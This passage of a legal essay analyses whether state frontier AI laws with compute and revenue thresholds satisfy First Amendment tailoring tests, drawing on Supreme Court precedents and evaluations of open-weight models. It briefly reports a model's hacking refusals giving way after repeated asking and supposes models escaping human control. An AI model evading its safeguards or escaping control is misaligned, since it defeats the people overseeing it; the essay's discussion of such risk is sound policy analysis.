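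Later training can also push a harmless model over the threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then improves it for customer service in three rounds of 4 × 10^24 each. The total is 1.02 × 10^26, which makes it a frontier model even though the extra training made it no more dangerous. The total would be the same if those three rounds had taught the model to refuse requests for help with weapons. Few models are likely to be this close to the threshold at any one time, so such cases are more an embarrassment for the state than a large part of the burden.

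### What the definition already leaves out

A state can reply that it does not rely on compute alone. A frontier model must also be a foundation model, which excludes large specialised systems that would otherwise make the law look poorly tailored.

So far the definition has had little to exclude. Epoch AI searched for image, audio, biology and game-playing models above 10^25 operations and found none that developers had publicly disclosed. A threshold of 10^26 operations would therefore have excluded every disclosed model of these kinds, even without the definition. The definition will matter more as specialised models grow.

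Video generators are the likely test case. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's Sora and two versions of Google DeepMind's Veo probably took more than 10^25 operations, and a later generation could well exceed 10^26. The definition requires a model to be "designed for generality of output", and whether video generators qualify is debatable, because they can depict almost any subject but produce only video. They cannot write a protocol or run a program, so they are unlikely to give anyone expert-level help with a weapon. If the definition covers them, they are the kind of recognisable harmless class that a challenger needs. An attorney general could easily remove the problem by announcing that the definition does not cover them.

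### How Turner II measured a burden

The Supreme Court has used numbers in a similar inquiry. A 1992 federal law required cable systems to carry local broadcast stations on some of their channels, because Congress feared that cable operators would otherwise drop the stations and ruin many of them. In 1994 the Court decided that intermediate scrutiny applied to these "must-carry" rules, but it wanted more evidence about their effects. The parties spent another 18 months assembling a record of tens of thousands of pages. In *Turner Broadcasting System v. FCC* (1997), known as *Turner II*, the Court upheld the rules 5–4 in an opinion by Justice Kennedy, who had also written *Ward*.

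The full opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, relied on figures for the whole industry:

- Of 11,628 cable systems, 94.5% had not had to drop any programming.
- The other 5.5% had dropped an average of 1.22 services each.
- Operators had met their obligations 87% of the time by using channels that were previously empty.
- Cable systems nationwide still carried 99.8% of the programming they had carried before.

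By these figures, about 640 cable systems had dropped a total of about 780 services. The cable companies did not seriously dispute the numbers but argued that national averages hid the crowding on urban systems and that the rules still caused "thousands of real and individual infringements of speech."

Kennedy then counted as the burden only the 5,880 cable channels that broadcast stations had gained because of the rules. Stations occupied another 30,006 channels, but cable operators had carried those voluntarily before the law, and the companies admitted that they would keep most of them anyway. The companies also conceded that they would drop most of the added stations if they could, so the same 5,880 channels roughly measured the benefit. Since the burden matched the benefit, he concluded that the rules were narrowly tailored.

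The companies also raised the objection an AI developer would make, that the rules imposed a burden in cases where it achieved nothing. The rules protected a station even when the cable operator had no anticompetitive motive for dropping it, and even when the station would have survived without cable. Kennedy was not persuaded that either situation was "so prevalent that must carry is substantially overbroad". A developer therefore has to show that harmless models are common among those the law covers. Finding a few above the threshold is not enough, much as Albertini could not win by showing that he himself was no threat to the base.

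Kennedy gave no figure for how common the pointless cases were. Justice O'Connor objected in dissent that he had assumed most decisions to drop a station were anticompetitive, and had never examined whether the breadth of the rules suited that problem. A state that assumed most large models were dangerous could face the same criticism. Judges might also defer less to a state, because Kennedy stressed the substantial deference that courts owe to the predictions of Congress.

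His treatment of the 30,006 channels could help a state more. Brookings observes that much of SB 53 codifies practices that major companies already claim to follow, and that Anthropic endorsed the final bill. If a developer would publish a safety framework anyway, a state could argue that the law's burden is only whatever the developer had to add. But the cable companies had conceded the point, and a developer is unlikely to. It could testify that it would publish less, or different things, or nothing in a year when its tests went badly. A company that publishes voluntarily can also choose its own words and stop when it wants, and it could do neither under a statute with penalties of $1 million or more. The argument would probably reduce the burden that a court attributes to the law without eliminating it.

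In another respect, the comparison favours the challenger. Justice Breyer, who supplied the fifth vote in Turner II, noted that the burden on cable systems would diminish as they added channels. A fixed compute threshold, by contrast, covers more models every year. A state that wins with figures from 2026 could face a second challenge in 2029 with figures much worse for its case.

### Donor lists that California rarely used

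The best precedent for a challenger is a case about charities. California required charities that raised money in the state to send the attorney general a federal tax form, Schedule B, listing the names and addresses of their major donors. The attorney general wanted the forms in order to police fraud. *Divided court invalidates California donor disclosure rules* (Howe, 2021) reports that the requirement applied to nearly all of the 60,000 charities that did business in California. Two of them sued, arguing that fear of reprisals would keep donors away.

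In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Supreme Court struck down California's Schedule B requirement by six votes to three. It applied "exacting scrutiny", a standard for laws that compel groups to disclose their supporters. Such a law must be substantially related to an important interest and narrowly tailored to it, though it need not be the least restrictive means. Chief Justice Roberts accepted that preventing fraud was important, but found a "dramatic mismatch" between that interest and the requirement. California did not use Schedule B to start investigations, and the trial court had found little evidence that investigators relied on it to detect fraud. Investigators who suspected a charity could request its form with a subpoena or an audit letter, and the evidence at trial did not show that this worked any worse. The requirement was still administratively convenient,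 but that could not justify the burden.

The Court struck down the requirement in all its applications, without asking which charities had donors who feared disclosure. It did not matter that some donors were happy to have their names disclosed, or that the federal government already had the same information. A developer bringing a facial challenge to a frontier AI duty would likewise try to show that the state collects a great deal of information from harmless developers and does almost nothing with it.

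Frontier AI laws cover a handful of companies rather than 60,000 charities, and the companies' filings do not expose anyone's political associations, so exacting scrutiny might not apply at all. But its tailoring rule is close enough to Ward's that a court could borrow the reasoning.

The duties most like Schedule B require developers to send information only to the state, such as regular summaries of risks from a developer's internal use of its models. If trained staff read the summaries, compare them and ask questions, the state can show a use that California could not. If no one reads them, the developer has a good argument against the duty, however dangerous some of the models may be. Published frameworks and transparency reports are easier to defend on this ground, because researchers, customers and journalists can use them even if no official does.

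### Testing a model to find out

The state's main reply is that nobody knows a model is harmless until someone has tested it. To prevent catastrophes, a legislature first has to find out which models could contribute to one, so testing both harmless and dangerous models serves its purpose. Similarly, airport security doesn't waste effort by searching thousands of unarmed passengers, because that is how it finds the one with a weapon.

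This reply makes good use of a weakness in the state's case. If compute is a poor predictor of danger, regulators know less about a large model in advance and have more reason to examine it. Ward also supports judging the law by what the legislature could reasonably have concluded at the time.

An invented example shows how much depends on the reply. Suppose a law covers 60 models from 12 developers. Testing shows that 15 of the models are dangerous and 45 are harmless. Of the 45, experts could have identified six as harmless beforehand, perhaps because they were video generators or minor revisions of models that had already passed. Suppose too that the 15 dangerous models belong to nine of the developers, so that three developers have only harmless ones. The wasted share of the burden is then:

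| What counts as excess | Calculation | Wasted share |
|---|---|---|
| Every model that proves harmless | 45 of 60 models | 75% |
| Only models known in advance to be harmless | 6 of 60 models | 10% |
| Developers with no dangerous model | 3 of 12 developers | 25% |

A law that wastes 75% of its burden would very likely fail Ward's second question, and one that wastes 10% would very likely pass. The models are the same in both rows, so the case could depend on whether the judge accepts that finding out which models are dangerous is part of the law's goal. The developer count in the last row suits a duty each company has only once, such as writing a framework, because a company with one dangerous model and four harmless ones would need the framework anyway.

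The reply works best for duties that produce knowledge about danger, such as risk assessments and summaries of their results. The Illinois audit helps less directly, by checking that developers follow their frameworks. Incident reports reveal dangers that earlier tests missed, and they place very little burden on the developer of a harmless model, who should seldom have an incident to report. A court that accepts the reply should use the 10% figure for all these duties.

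This argument helps the state much less with the basic transparency report. For a frontier developer below the revenue threshold, that report contains only simple facts and no risk assessment. The facts may be useful to the public for other reasons, but they don't show whether the model could help to make a weapon. So the state cannot discount the 39 models whose harmlessness was unknown, and the wasted share goes back towards 75%. This is awkward for the state because the report is one of the few duties that the compute threshold imposes without the revenue threshold. The state's best defence is that the report is short and factual, so even a high proportion of waste is a small burden.

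The reply also weakens over time, because once tests have shown that the 39 models are harmless, the state can no longer claim ignorance about them. If the same 60 models were still under the same duties a year later, all 45 harmless ones would be known to be harmless, and the 10% figure would have risen to 75%. None of the three statutes releases a developer because its model has tested well, since coverage depends only on compute and revenue. States would answer that a clean result is not permanent, because developers add tools and training to models after release and users discover abilities that the tests missed. That justifies some repeat testing, though the justification weakens with every clean result. Large developers also write their own frameworks, so they may be able to adopt lighter procedures for models that have already passed. A state that allowed this would have a better case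 than one that demanded the full process each year.

The same thing can happen to a whole class of models. If the median forecast is right, the law might cover 235 models by 2030. Suppose, again only for illustration, that 120 of them are no more capable than models that passed every test years before. Experts would then know in advance that 51% of the covered models were harmless, and the reply would no longer protect the threshold. If the older models had failed their tests, the same comparison would support the state's case.

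Ignorance alone would also justify testing every model, because nobody can be certain about an untested model with 10^24 operations either. To defend a threshold of 10^26, the state needs some reason to believe that models above it are dangerous often enough to be worth testing. In the invented example it has one, because a quarter of the covered models turn out to be dangerous. The necessary rate could be far lower when the harm is 50 deaths. A court would probably accept a few percent, but no decision sets a number.

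California could have made the same argument in Bonta, since nobody knows which charity is fraudulent until someone investigates. It lost largely because its investigators seldom looked at the forms. A state that justifies assessments by the need to find dangerous models would have to show that someone examines the results and that bad results lead to action. If several years of assessments identified no dangerous models and changed no one's conduct, a developer could fairly say that the state had collected the information for its own sake.

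## Dangerous models the thresholds miss

A developer whose model was trained with more than 10^26 operations may object that rivals below the threshold pose the same danger but have no duties. This objection bears mainly on Ward's first question, whether the government would achieve its interest less effectively without the rule. It cannot show that the law burdens speech unnecessarily, because the law does not burden the models it leaves out. But if enough dangerous models fall below the threshold, a court may doubt that the duties prevent catastrophes, or that the legislature meant them to.

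### How a model below the threshold can be dangerous

Better training methods let a developer get the same ability from less compute. In July 2025 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2, an open-weight model that uses 32 billion parameters for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens, so by the usual formula the initial run took 6 × (3.2 × 10^10) × (1.55 × 10^13), or about 3 × 10^24 operations. On several coding tests K2 came close to Claude Opus 4, for which Epoch AI's speculative estimate is 1.5 × 10^26. If both figures are right, K2 took about a fiftieth as much compute as Opus 4. According to Moonshot's *Kimi K3*, the company's 2026 model is about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into ability.

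Gains like these gradually bring a dangerous ability within reach of models below a fixed threshold. Suppose the ability first appears in a model trained with C operations, and the compute it takes falls by a factor of g each year. The number of years until a developer can reach it with 10^26 operations is:

t = ln(C / 10^26) / ln(g)

Epoch AI cites estimates of g between 1.8 and 5.3. An ability that first appeared at 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the compute used to train Grok 4, would therefore be available at the threshold after one to three years, and one that first appeared at 5 × 10^27 after two to seven years.

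A model that catches up quickly may still be above the threshold. If a rival model matches Grok 4 after six months through better methods alone, it still needs between 2.2 × 10^26 and 3.7 × 10^26 operations, enough to count as a frontier model.

Distillation can be much faster. A developer collects the outputs of a strong model and trains a smaller one to reproduce them, so the smaller model doesn't have to learn the same skills from raw data. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on a trillion tokens of such outputs would take 1.8 × 10^23 operations, less than 1/500 of the threshold. The statutes don't mention the compute used to train the model that supplied the data, so on the most natural reading it doesn't count toward the smaller model's total.

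The statutes also ignore how much computation a model uses when it runs. A user can often get better results from a finished model by letting it work longer or try again. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and the institute tracked how many steps the model completed.

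Processing that many tokens takes very little computation compared with training. Running a model takes about two operations per token for each parameter in use. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, an analysis of open-weight models, reports that DeepSeek V4-Pro, one of the models in the test, uses 49 billion parameters per token. An attempt with 100 million tokens therefore takes about 10^19 operations, a ten-millionth of the threshold, and AISI put its price at $1.19. Extra time does not make up for every weakness, though. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6 up to the eleventh step and then got stuck.

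In biology, the training data can matter more than the amount of compute. In 2025 the Arc Institute in California released Evo 2, a DNA model with 40 billion parameters trained on 9.3 trillion letters of genetic code. By the same formula, training took about 2.2 × 10^24 operations, a forty-fifth of the threshold. The developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants, because a model trained on them might help someone design a pathogen. Including those genomes would have taken hardly any more compute and could have made the model considerably more dangerous. It is uncertain how much such a model would help a novice, since someone would still have to build the organism.

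The state laws probably would not cover Evo 2 at any compute threshold, because they apply only to models designed for general output, and Evo 2 produces only DNA sequences. The 2023 executive order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models, but the states copied only its general threshold.

### The strongest open-weight models of 2026

Much of the public evidence of danger below the threshold concerns hacking by Chinese open-weight models. AISI tested models on 70 short problems in skills such as finding software flaws and breaking cryptography. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, which users can reach only through the developer. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a closed model from five months earlier. On the simulated network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the institute measured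 gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found that GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026. But it judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the next version, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Epoch AI and the British institute used different tests, so this figure does not show that the gap had grown since the summer. Later that month, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had used security fixes for the Firefox browser that were public but had not yet reached users to build working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each.

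The leading open-weight model in early December 2026 was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights became public on November 4. An earlier comparison of general ability, published by Epoch AI in May 2026, found that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

It is harder to establish how much compute went into these models. The formula at least shows how much data a developer would have needed to reach the threshold in the initial run:

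| Model | Parameters used per token | Tokens needed to reach 10^26 | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 32 billion | 520 trillion | About 3 × 10^24 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 49 billion | 340 trillion | Unknown, very probably below 10^26 |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | 160 trillion | Unknown, probably below 10^26 |

The figure of 104 billion for K3 comes from Moonshot AI. To reach the threshold, the company would have needed ten times as much data as it used for K2 a year earlier. Compute used for reinforcement learning also counts under the statutes and could make up some of the difference. There appears to be no public estimate of training compute for K3.1 Pro or GLM-5.3, so a litigant should not assume that either is below 10^26.

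Smaller models give firmer evidence. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on consumer graphics cards matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. A model with 30 billion parameters, which is large for such a card, would need about 560 trillion training tokens to reach the threshold, so these models were almost certainly below it.

This evidence shows that models below the threshold can be highly capable, but not that they pose a danger of catastrophe in the statutory sense. AISI's simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds there might fail against a well-defended bank or power company. A developer that argues GLM-5.3 is as dangerous as its own covered model also concedes that its model is dangerous, which weakens any claim that the threshold catches harmless models.

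### Newsom's veto of SB 1047

California's governor made the developer's argument when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill that would have required developers of large models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", and that smaller, specialised models might prove "equally or even more dangerous". He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to a large system's most basic functions. He wanted any framework to be based on an empirical study of where AI systems and their abilities were heading.

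A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also relies on a compute threshold. Any challenger in California will quote his veto message, but its legal value is limited. He was predicting what might happen and gave no example of a dangerous small model. He was also explaining why he thought a different bill was bad policy, and under Ward a law can be imperfect policy and still be narrowly tailored. The message is more useful as proof that the state knew about the problem in 2024. If California is still defending the same threshold years later without having looked at smaller models, a judge may reasonably ask why.

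### When covering too little is a defect

The leading authority on underinclusive laws is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Williams-Yulee v. The Florida Bar* (2015). Lanell Williams-Yulee, a lawyer running for a county judgeship in Florida in 2009, mailed voters a letter asking for campaign contributions. Florida bars judicial candidates from personally asking for money, to protect public confidence in the courts, and its supreme court ordered that she be reprimanded. She pointed out that a candidate's campaign committee could ask the same people for money. The candidate could then find out who had given and send thank-you notes.

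Chief Justice Roberts upheld the rule, although the Court applied strict scrutiny. He thought it "somewhat counterintuitive" to argue that a law violates the First Amendment by restricting too little speech. The First Amendment contains no separate rule against underinclusive laws, and policymakers may start with "their most pressing concerns". Florida could reasonably think that a personal request from a judicial candidate puts more pressure on a donor than a request from a committee.

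Roberts did allow a challenger to use gaps in a law as evidence that the government's stated purpose is a pretext for disfavouring a speaker or viewpoint, or that the law does not actually advance that purpose. A gap is relevant when the government regulates one part of a problem but not another part that affects its interest "in a comparable way". If a state can survive these arguments under strict scrutiny, it should survive them more easily under intermediate scrutiny.

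### Pretext

Roberts's example of pretext was Hialeah, Florida, which banned ritual animal sacrifice in the name of public health and animal welfare but allowed much other conduct that harmed both. To make a similar case against a frontier AI law, a developer would have to show that the state wanted to burden certain companies, or certain outputs of their models, and used catastrophic risk as a pretext.

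The compute threshold gives little reason to think that the states used catastrophic risk as a cover for targeting particular companies or opinions. It applies to any company that trains a large enough foundation model, whatever opinions the model expresses, and it has covered developers as different as Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The states took the number from a federal order on the same subject, so they did not pick it to catch a particular company. In SB 53's findings, the California legislature acknowledged that models behind the frontier may come to pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that it may need to pass further legislation if they do. It would have had little reason to mention this if catastrophic risk were only a cover.

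A court might decide differently if there were direct evidence of motive, such as a sponsor's statement that the bill would punish a company for its chatbot's political answers. Exempting small developers from the heavier duties is also more open to challenge than the compute threshold, because the exemption depends on a company's size rather than anything about its model.

### Laws that do not advance their goal

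Roberts illustrated his other inference with Smith v. Daily Mail Publishing Co. (1979). West Virginia prohibited newspapers from naming juvenile defendants but let radio and television stations name them. The law therefore failed in its purpose of protecting the defendants' privacy, since stations could broadcast the names that newspapers had to withhold.

Other problems can be partly solved. If a city quiets one of two loudspeakers, the neighbours are better off even though the other is still playing. Whether a gap below the compute threshold defeats a frontier AI law therefore depends on how a catastrophe would happen.

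An attacker who wants help with a weapon can switch models. If six developers make their models refuse and a seventh, equally capable model is available without safeguards, the attacker will use the seventh, and the duties on the other six will have achieved little. The risk of a model escaping human control is different because each model adds to the total, as each loudspeaker adds to the noise. Suppose, for illustration, that each of seven models has a 1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe by escaping, and that the duties halve the chance for the six that the law covers. The expected number of catastrophes falls from 0.07 to 0.04 a year, even though the law doesn't cover the seventh model.

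The statutes address both misuse and loss of control, so a state can defend a framework or risk assessment that deals with both, even if a court thinks attackers could use uncovered models instead. A duty aimed only at stopping attackers would be more vulnerable to challenge. Even then, the challenger would have to show that the uncovered models are adequate substitutes. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was well behind the best closed models, which suggests that uncovered models may not be adequate for the most demanding attacks.

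### Cincinnati's newsracks

In *City of Cincinnati v. Discovery Network, Inc.* (1993), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against a law partly because it dealt with so little of the problem. Cincinnati had let two companies put 62 racks on its streets for free magazines promoting adult education courses and homes for sale. In 1990 it ordered them to remove the racks, citing safety and street appearance. Between 1,500 and 2,000 newsracks stood on public property, nearly all for ordinary newspapers, so the order affected only 3% or 4% of them. The trial judge called that number "minute", and the appeals court described the gains in safety and beauty as "paltry".

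The city answered that every rack it removed made the streets a little safer and tidier. Justice Stevens accepted this but still ruled against the city, because the 62 racks were no more harmful than those it allowed to stay. The difference between advertising and news had no bearing on safety or appearance, and newspaper racks arguably did more harm because there were so many more of them. The city had also relied on an old ordinance against littering with handbills, and had not tried to regulate the size, shape or number of newsracks.

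A developer could argue that a state closely repeats Cincinnati's argument when it defends its law by saying that regulating each covered model reduces the danger a little. The parallel breaks down because a newsrack is equally ugly whatever is inside it, while larger models are generally more capable, even though capability is only loosely related to danger. Stevens also called the holding narrow and left open whether better evidence could justify treating the two kinds of newsrack differently. He found that the ban depended on what the publications said, and a compute threshold does not depend on what a model says.

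To use the case well, a challenger would need to prove both that the law covers only a small part of the danger and that models just above the threshold are no more dangerous than models just below it. A model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is plausibly no more dangerous than one trained with 9 × 10^25, but the same would be true at any numerical boundary, so the comparison must cover the whole range of models on each side.

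### TikTok's competitors

In 2025, the Supreme Court rejected TikTok's objection that Congress had left out other applications that could collect just as much data about Americans, including platforms that mainly carry product or travel reviews. The Court repeated Roberts's statement that the government need not address a whole problem at once. It added that Congress had good reason to single out TikTok, because the platform had 170 million American users and a foreign adversary could control it.

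TikTok also argued that China was unlikely to demand its data because China had more effective ways to get the same information. This is the same argument as the one that an attacker can switch models, except that the attacker is a government. The justices thought it was enough that Congress had drawn a reasonable inference from substantial evidence. They noted that China had spent years assembling data on Americans, but did not require proof that it had ever used TikTok to do so.

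A state needs to identify a special characteristic of the models it covers, as Congress did for TikTok. Training compute is a weaker one than control by a foreign adversary, but it is at least related to what a model can do. The justices also stressed that a law aimed at any other speaker would require a separate inquiry, so a state can follow their approach but can't assume its own law would be upheld.

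### The one-third line in Paxton

In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law with a numerical threshold under intermediate scrutiny. The Texas law requires a commercial website to check visitors' ages if more than one-third of its material is sexual material harmful to minors. The pornography companies that sued pointed out that children can easily find the same material through social media and search engines, which don't have to check ages.

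The Texas law covers a site with 1,000 videos if 340 of them are sexual, but a social network with a billion posts could have 50 million sexual ones and remain exempt because they make up only 5% of the total. Justice Thomas nevertheless found the line reasonable, because Texas could conclude that a site with a higher proportion of such material is less suitable for children. He also accepted the law's explicit exemption for search engines, because they have less control over the sites they link to.

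Thomas asked only whether the sites above the line were, as a group, more of a problem than the sites below it. He did not ask why Texas had chosen a third instead of a quarter or a half, or how many children found pornography on the exempt sites. This approach strongly favours a state with a compute threshold. Suppose 10 of the 30 models above 10^26 operations are dangerous, and so are 10 of the 300 models below it. The law would miss half of the dangerous models, but a model above the threshold would be ten times as likely to be dangerous as one below it (33% against about 3%). By Thomas's reasoning, that is enough to justify treating the two groups differently.

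His comment about search engines helps explain another gap. A company that runs or lightly fine-tunes someone else's open-weight model has no duties under the state laws. It knows less than the original developer about why the model behaves as it does, and it made fewer of the decisions that determined the model's abilities.

The analogy has weaknesses. Texas measured the harmful material itself, while compute is an input to a model that may or may not be harmful. A developer would say a compute threshold is like requiring age checks on every website with more than a certain number of servers. The companies in Paxton also objected to what the law left out, not to the choice of one-third, so the Court did not need to say what would make a number arbitrary. The three dissenting justices would have applied strict scrutiny.

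### Whether the most capable models are still the most pressing concern

A state's most natural defence is Roberts's phrase about pressing concerns, but that defence assumes that the largest models are the most worrying. If an open-weight model can do the same things six months later, a challenger can argue that the state has its priorities backwards.

The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, fix safeguards when someone gets around them and withdraw the model altogether. None of that is possible once people have downloaded the weights. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the hacking tasks at first but complied when AISI asked again a few times. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, the nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or risky biology tasks it set. A slightly weaker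 model that anyone can use without supervision may well be more dangerous than the best model behind a guarded service. If so, a law that applies to the guarded service but misses the open model regulates the less dangerous of the two.

The state's first answer is that new dangers appear earliest in closed models, because those have always been the most capable in AISI's tests. In April 2026 two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in hacking ability the institute had recorded. AISI describes the delay before open models catch up as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best systems to find and fix weaknesses. A frontier developer's risk assessment or incident report in February gives a state some idea of what anyone may be able to download by August. The quick arrival of cheaper models makes that early warning more valuable.

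A state can also point out that lowering the threshold would do little to bring most of these models within its reach. Moonshot and Z.ai are in China, and an American state would struggle to enforce a penalty against either of them. If open-weight developers keep building larger models, some will exceed 10^26 operations, and the statutes make no exception for open weights.

On the evidence available in December 2026, the state has the better argument under intermediate scrutiny. It only has to show that it could reasonably start with closed frontier models, even if they are not the greatest danger, and their lead of several months is a reasonable basis for doing so. The state's argument is weaker for a duty that gives officials no new information, such as the basic transparency report, because early warning cannot justify that duty. It would also be weaker if an American company released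 an open-weight model below the threshold that could do what covered models do, since the state could no longer attribute the gap in coverage to the limits of its reach.

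## The revenue line and the exemption of small developers

The revenue threshold measures only the developer, unlike the compute threshold, which roughly measures the model. Suppose two developers train identical models. One has $600 million in annual revenue and faces the heavier duties, while the other has $400 million and faces only the lighter ones. The models are equally dangerous, so a state cannot justify the difference with the arguments it uses for compute and has to explain why a developer's financial resources should matter.

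### How $100 million became $500 million

California's SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train. The early July 2025 draft of Senator Scott Wiener's later bill, SB 53, had no dollar figure, but it protected small developers in another way. The attorney general could redefine by regulation which developers the bill covered, but only the legislature could add "less well-resourced" ones, even if the attorney general found that they might create a substantial catastrophic risk.

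The revenue threshold first appears in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a July 16 hearing. Wiener had agreed to limit the bill to developers with more than $100 million in annual revenue to avoid overburdening smaller startups. The committee noted that Anthropic had used the same figure in a transparency proposal nine days before the hearing.

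The committee presented the change as a response to the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, the experts whom Newsom convened after his veto. The group wrote that compute alone was an imperfect way to decide whom to regulate. But it also cautioned against thresholds based on a developer's characteristics, which might miss small firms with powerful models and catch huge companies in other industries only exploring AI. A challenger can therefore argue that California adopted the kind of threshold its own experts cautioned against.

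In September the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed an increase in the revenue threshold to $500 million among the amendments meant "to address opposition concerns". It gave no other reason for the increase. The same amendments created the lower tier of duties for developers below the threshold, who would have had no duties under the July version.

New York's original RAISE Act applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute to train frontier models, as Gluck explains in *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. The 2026 amendment replaced that test with California's.

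| Version | Dollar threshold | Duties of a frontier developer below it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | $100 million to train the model | None |
| SB 53, early July 2025 | None | Not applicable |
| SB 53, after the July hearing | $100 million in annual revenue | None |
| SB 53, as enacted | $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates | Basic transparency report, incident reports, whistleblower protections |
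| RAISE Act, as first passed | $100 million in total training compute | None |
| RAISE Act, as amended | $500 million in annual revenue, with affiliates | Basic transparency report, incident reports |

The move from cost to revenue weakened the link between the threshold and the model's capability. A developer that spends $100 million on training has probably built a capable model, but $500 million in revenue may come from products unrelated to AI.

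### Who falls on each side

A laboratory can be rich without having revenue. Safe Superintelligence had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 and had no product. Its training compute is not public, but if it trained a model above the compute threshold before it had customers, it would owe only the lighter duties, even though it could afford the heavier ones.

The affiliate rule closes part of this gap. If SB 53 had been in force when xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025, the relevant revenue would have been from 2024, when xAI on its own probably earned well under $500 million. But Elon Musk also controlled the social network X, which had revenue in the billions, so xAI would have counted as a large frontier developer. Without X's revenue, xAI would have had no duty to publish a framework, even though Grok-3 was the largest model then known.

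Measuring revenue over the preceding calendar year also creates a delay. A developer that earns $100 million in 2027 and $1 billion in 2028 does not become a large frontier developer until January 2029, even if it releases its most dangerous model in early 2028. AI companies can grow this fast, so the delay may matter more for them than for most regulated firms.

IBM, by contrast, has more than $60 billion in annual revenue, but training the 8-billion-parameter version of its Granite 3.0 model took less than 1% of the compute threshold. IBM trained it on about 12 trillion tokens, which by the usual formula took about 5.8 × 10^23 operations. A company whose models are all of that size has no duties under these laws. The compute threshold therefore addresses the experts' worry about established companies that are only exploring AI, at least until they can cheaply train models with 10^26 operations.

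Their example of a small but influential developer was DeepSeek, the Chinese maker of open-weight models. California's main business groups repeated the example when they argued that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size". But DeepSeek is a poor example of what the revenue threshold misses, because its V3 model falls below the law's compute threshold. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion parameters per token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. The law would not cover the model even if DeepSeek had Google's revenue.

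The revenue threshold would matter if an open-weight developer exceeded 10^26 operations. Such a developer gives its model away, so its revenue is a poor measure of how many people use the model. A firm with $50 million in revenue might have thousands of companies running its model on their servers and still owe only the lighter duties.

### Whether the exemption worsens the fit

These odd results are less damaging to the law under Ward than they may seem. A large developer that objects to the exemption is objecting that the law does not burden its smaller rivals. If a court removed only the exemption, the objector would have the same duties as before, and those rivals would have new ones. The gap in coverage could still be evidence of pretext or ineffectiveness, the two inferences that Williams-Yulee allows. Ineffectiveness would be hard to show while most of the companies that can afford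 such large training runs are also above the revenue threshold.

The exemption reduces the total burden on speech, as a state will also argue, but that does not show that the law fits its purpose any better. Suppose 12 frontier developers would each spend $2 million a year on the heavier duties, and four of them have only harmless models. Without a revenue threshold, the duties cost $24 million, and a third of that is wasted on harmless models. If the state exempts four small developers, one of which has only harmless models, the cost falls to $16 million, of which $6 million, or 37.5%, is wasted. The exemption has saved $8 million and made the fit slightly worse. With other numbers it might make the fit slightly better. If revenue has no relation to danger, the wasted share will on average stay the same.

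The most relevant decision on a size threshold for compelled publication is the Fourth Circuit's *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019). After Russian interference in the 2016 election, Maryland required websites with at least 100,000 unique monthly visitors from the United States to publish details of the political advertisements they accepted, including who had bought each one and for how much. The sites had 48 hours to publish the details and also had to keep records for the state to inspect. The *Washington Post*, the *Baltimore Sun* and several smaller publishers sued, and a federal judge blocked the state from enforcing the requirements against them.

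The Fourth Circuit affirmed, applying exacting scrutiny, the standard the Supreme Court later used in Bonta. It found that the law did little to stop foreign interference, which had come mainly through unpaid posts. It also thought the threshold was too low. The law treated the *Cecil Whig*, a local newspaper, like Facebook, although most of the interference took place on social media sites with millions of visitors a month. Maryland could not identify a single paid political advertisement from a foreign source on a news site.

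This criticism helps a state that exempts small developers, because Maryland lost partly for failing to exempt enough small platforms. By that reasoning, California moved in the right direction when it raised its threshold from $100 million to $500 million. The Fourth Circuit did not require states to always distinguish platforms by size, but it wanted concrete proof to justify such a broad law.

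The comparison is weaker on danger. A site's audience affects how many voters a foreign advertisement can reach, so a visitor count is somewhat related to the harm. A developer's revenue is less closely related to the risk of a catastrophe. Maryland's number was also hard to explain. The law professor Eric Goldman wrote in *Maryland Disclosure Requirements for Online Political Ads Violates the First Amendment* (2019) that it "feels arbitrary", though he sympathised with the legislators who had to choose one.

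### *Minneapolis Star* and the claim of singling out

A large developer would do better to argue that the state has singled it out from other speakers than to challenge the law's tailoring. If that argument succeeds, the court applies a stricter standard instead of Ward's lenient one.

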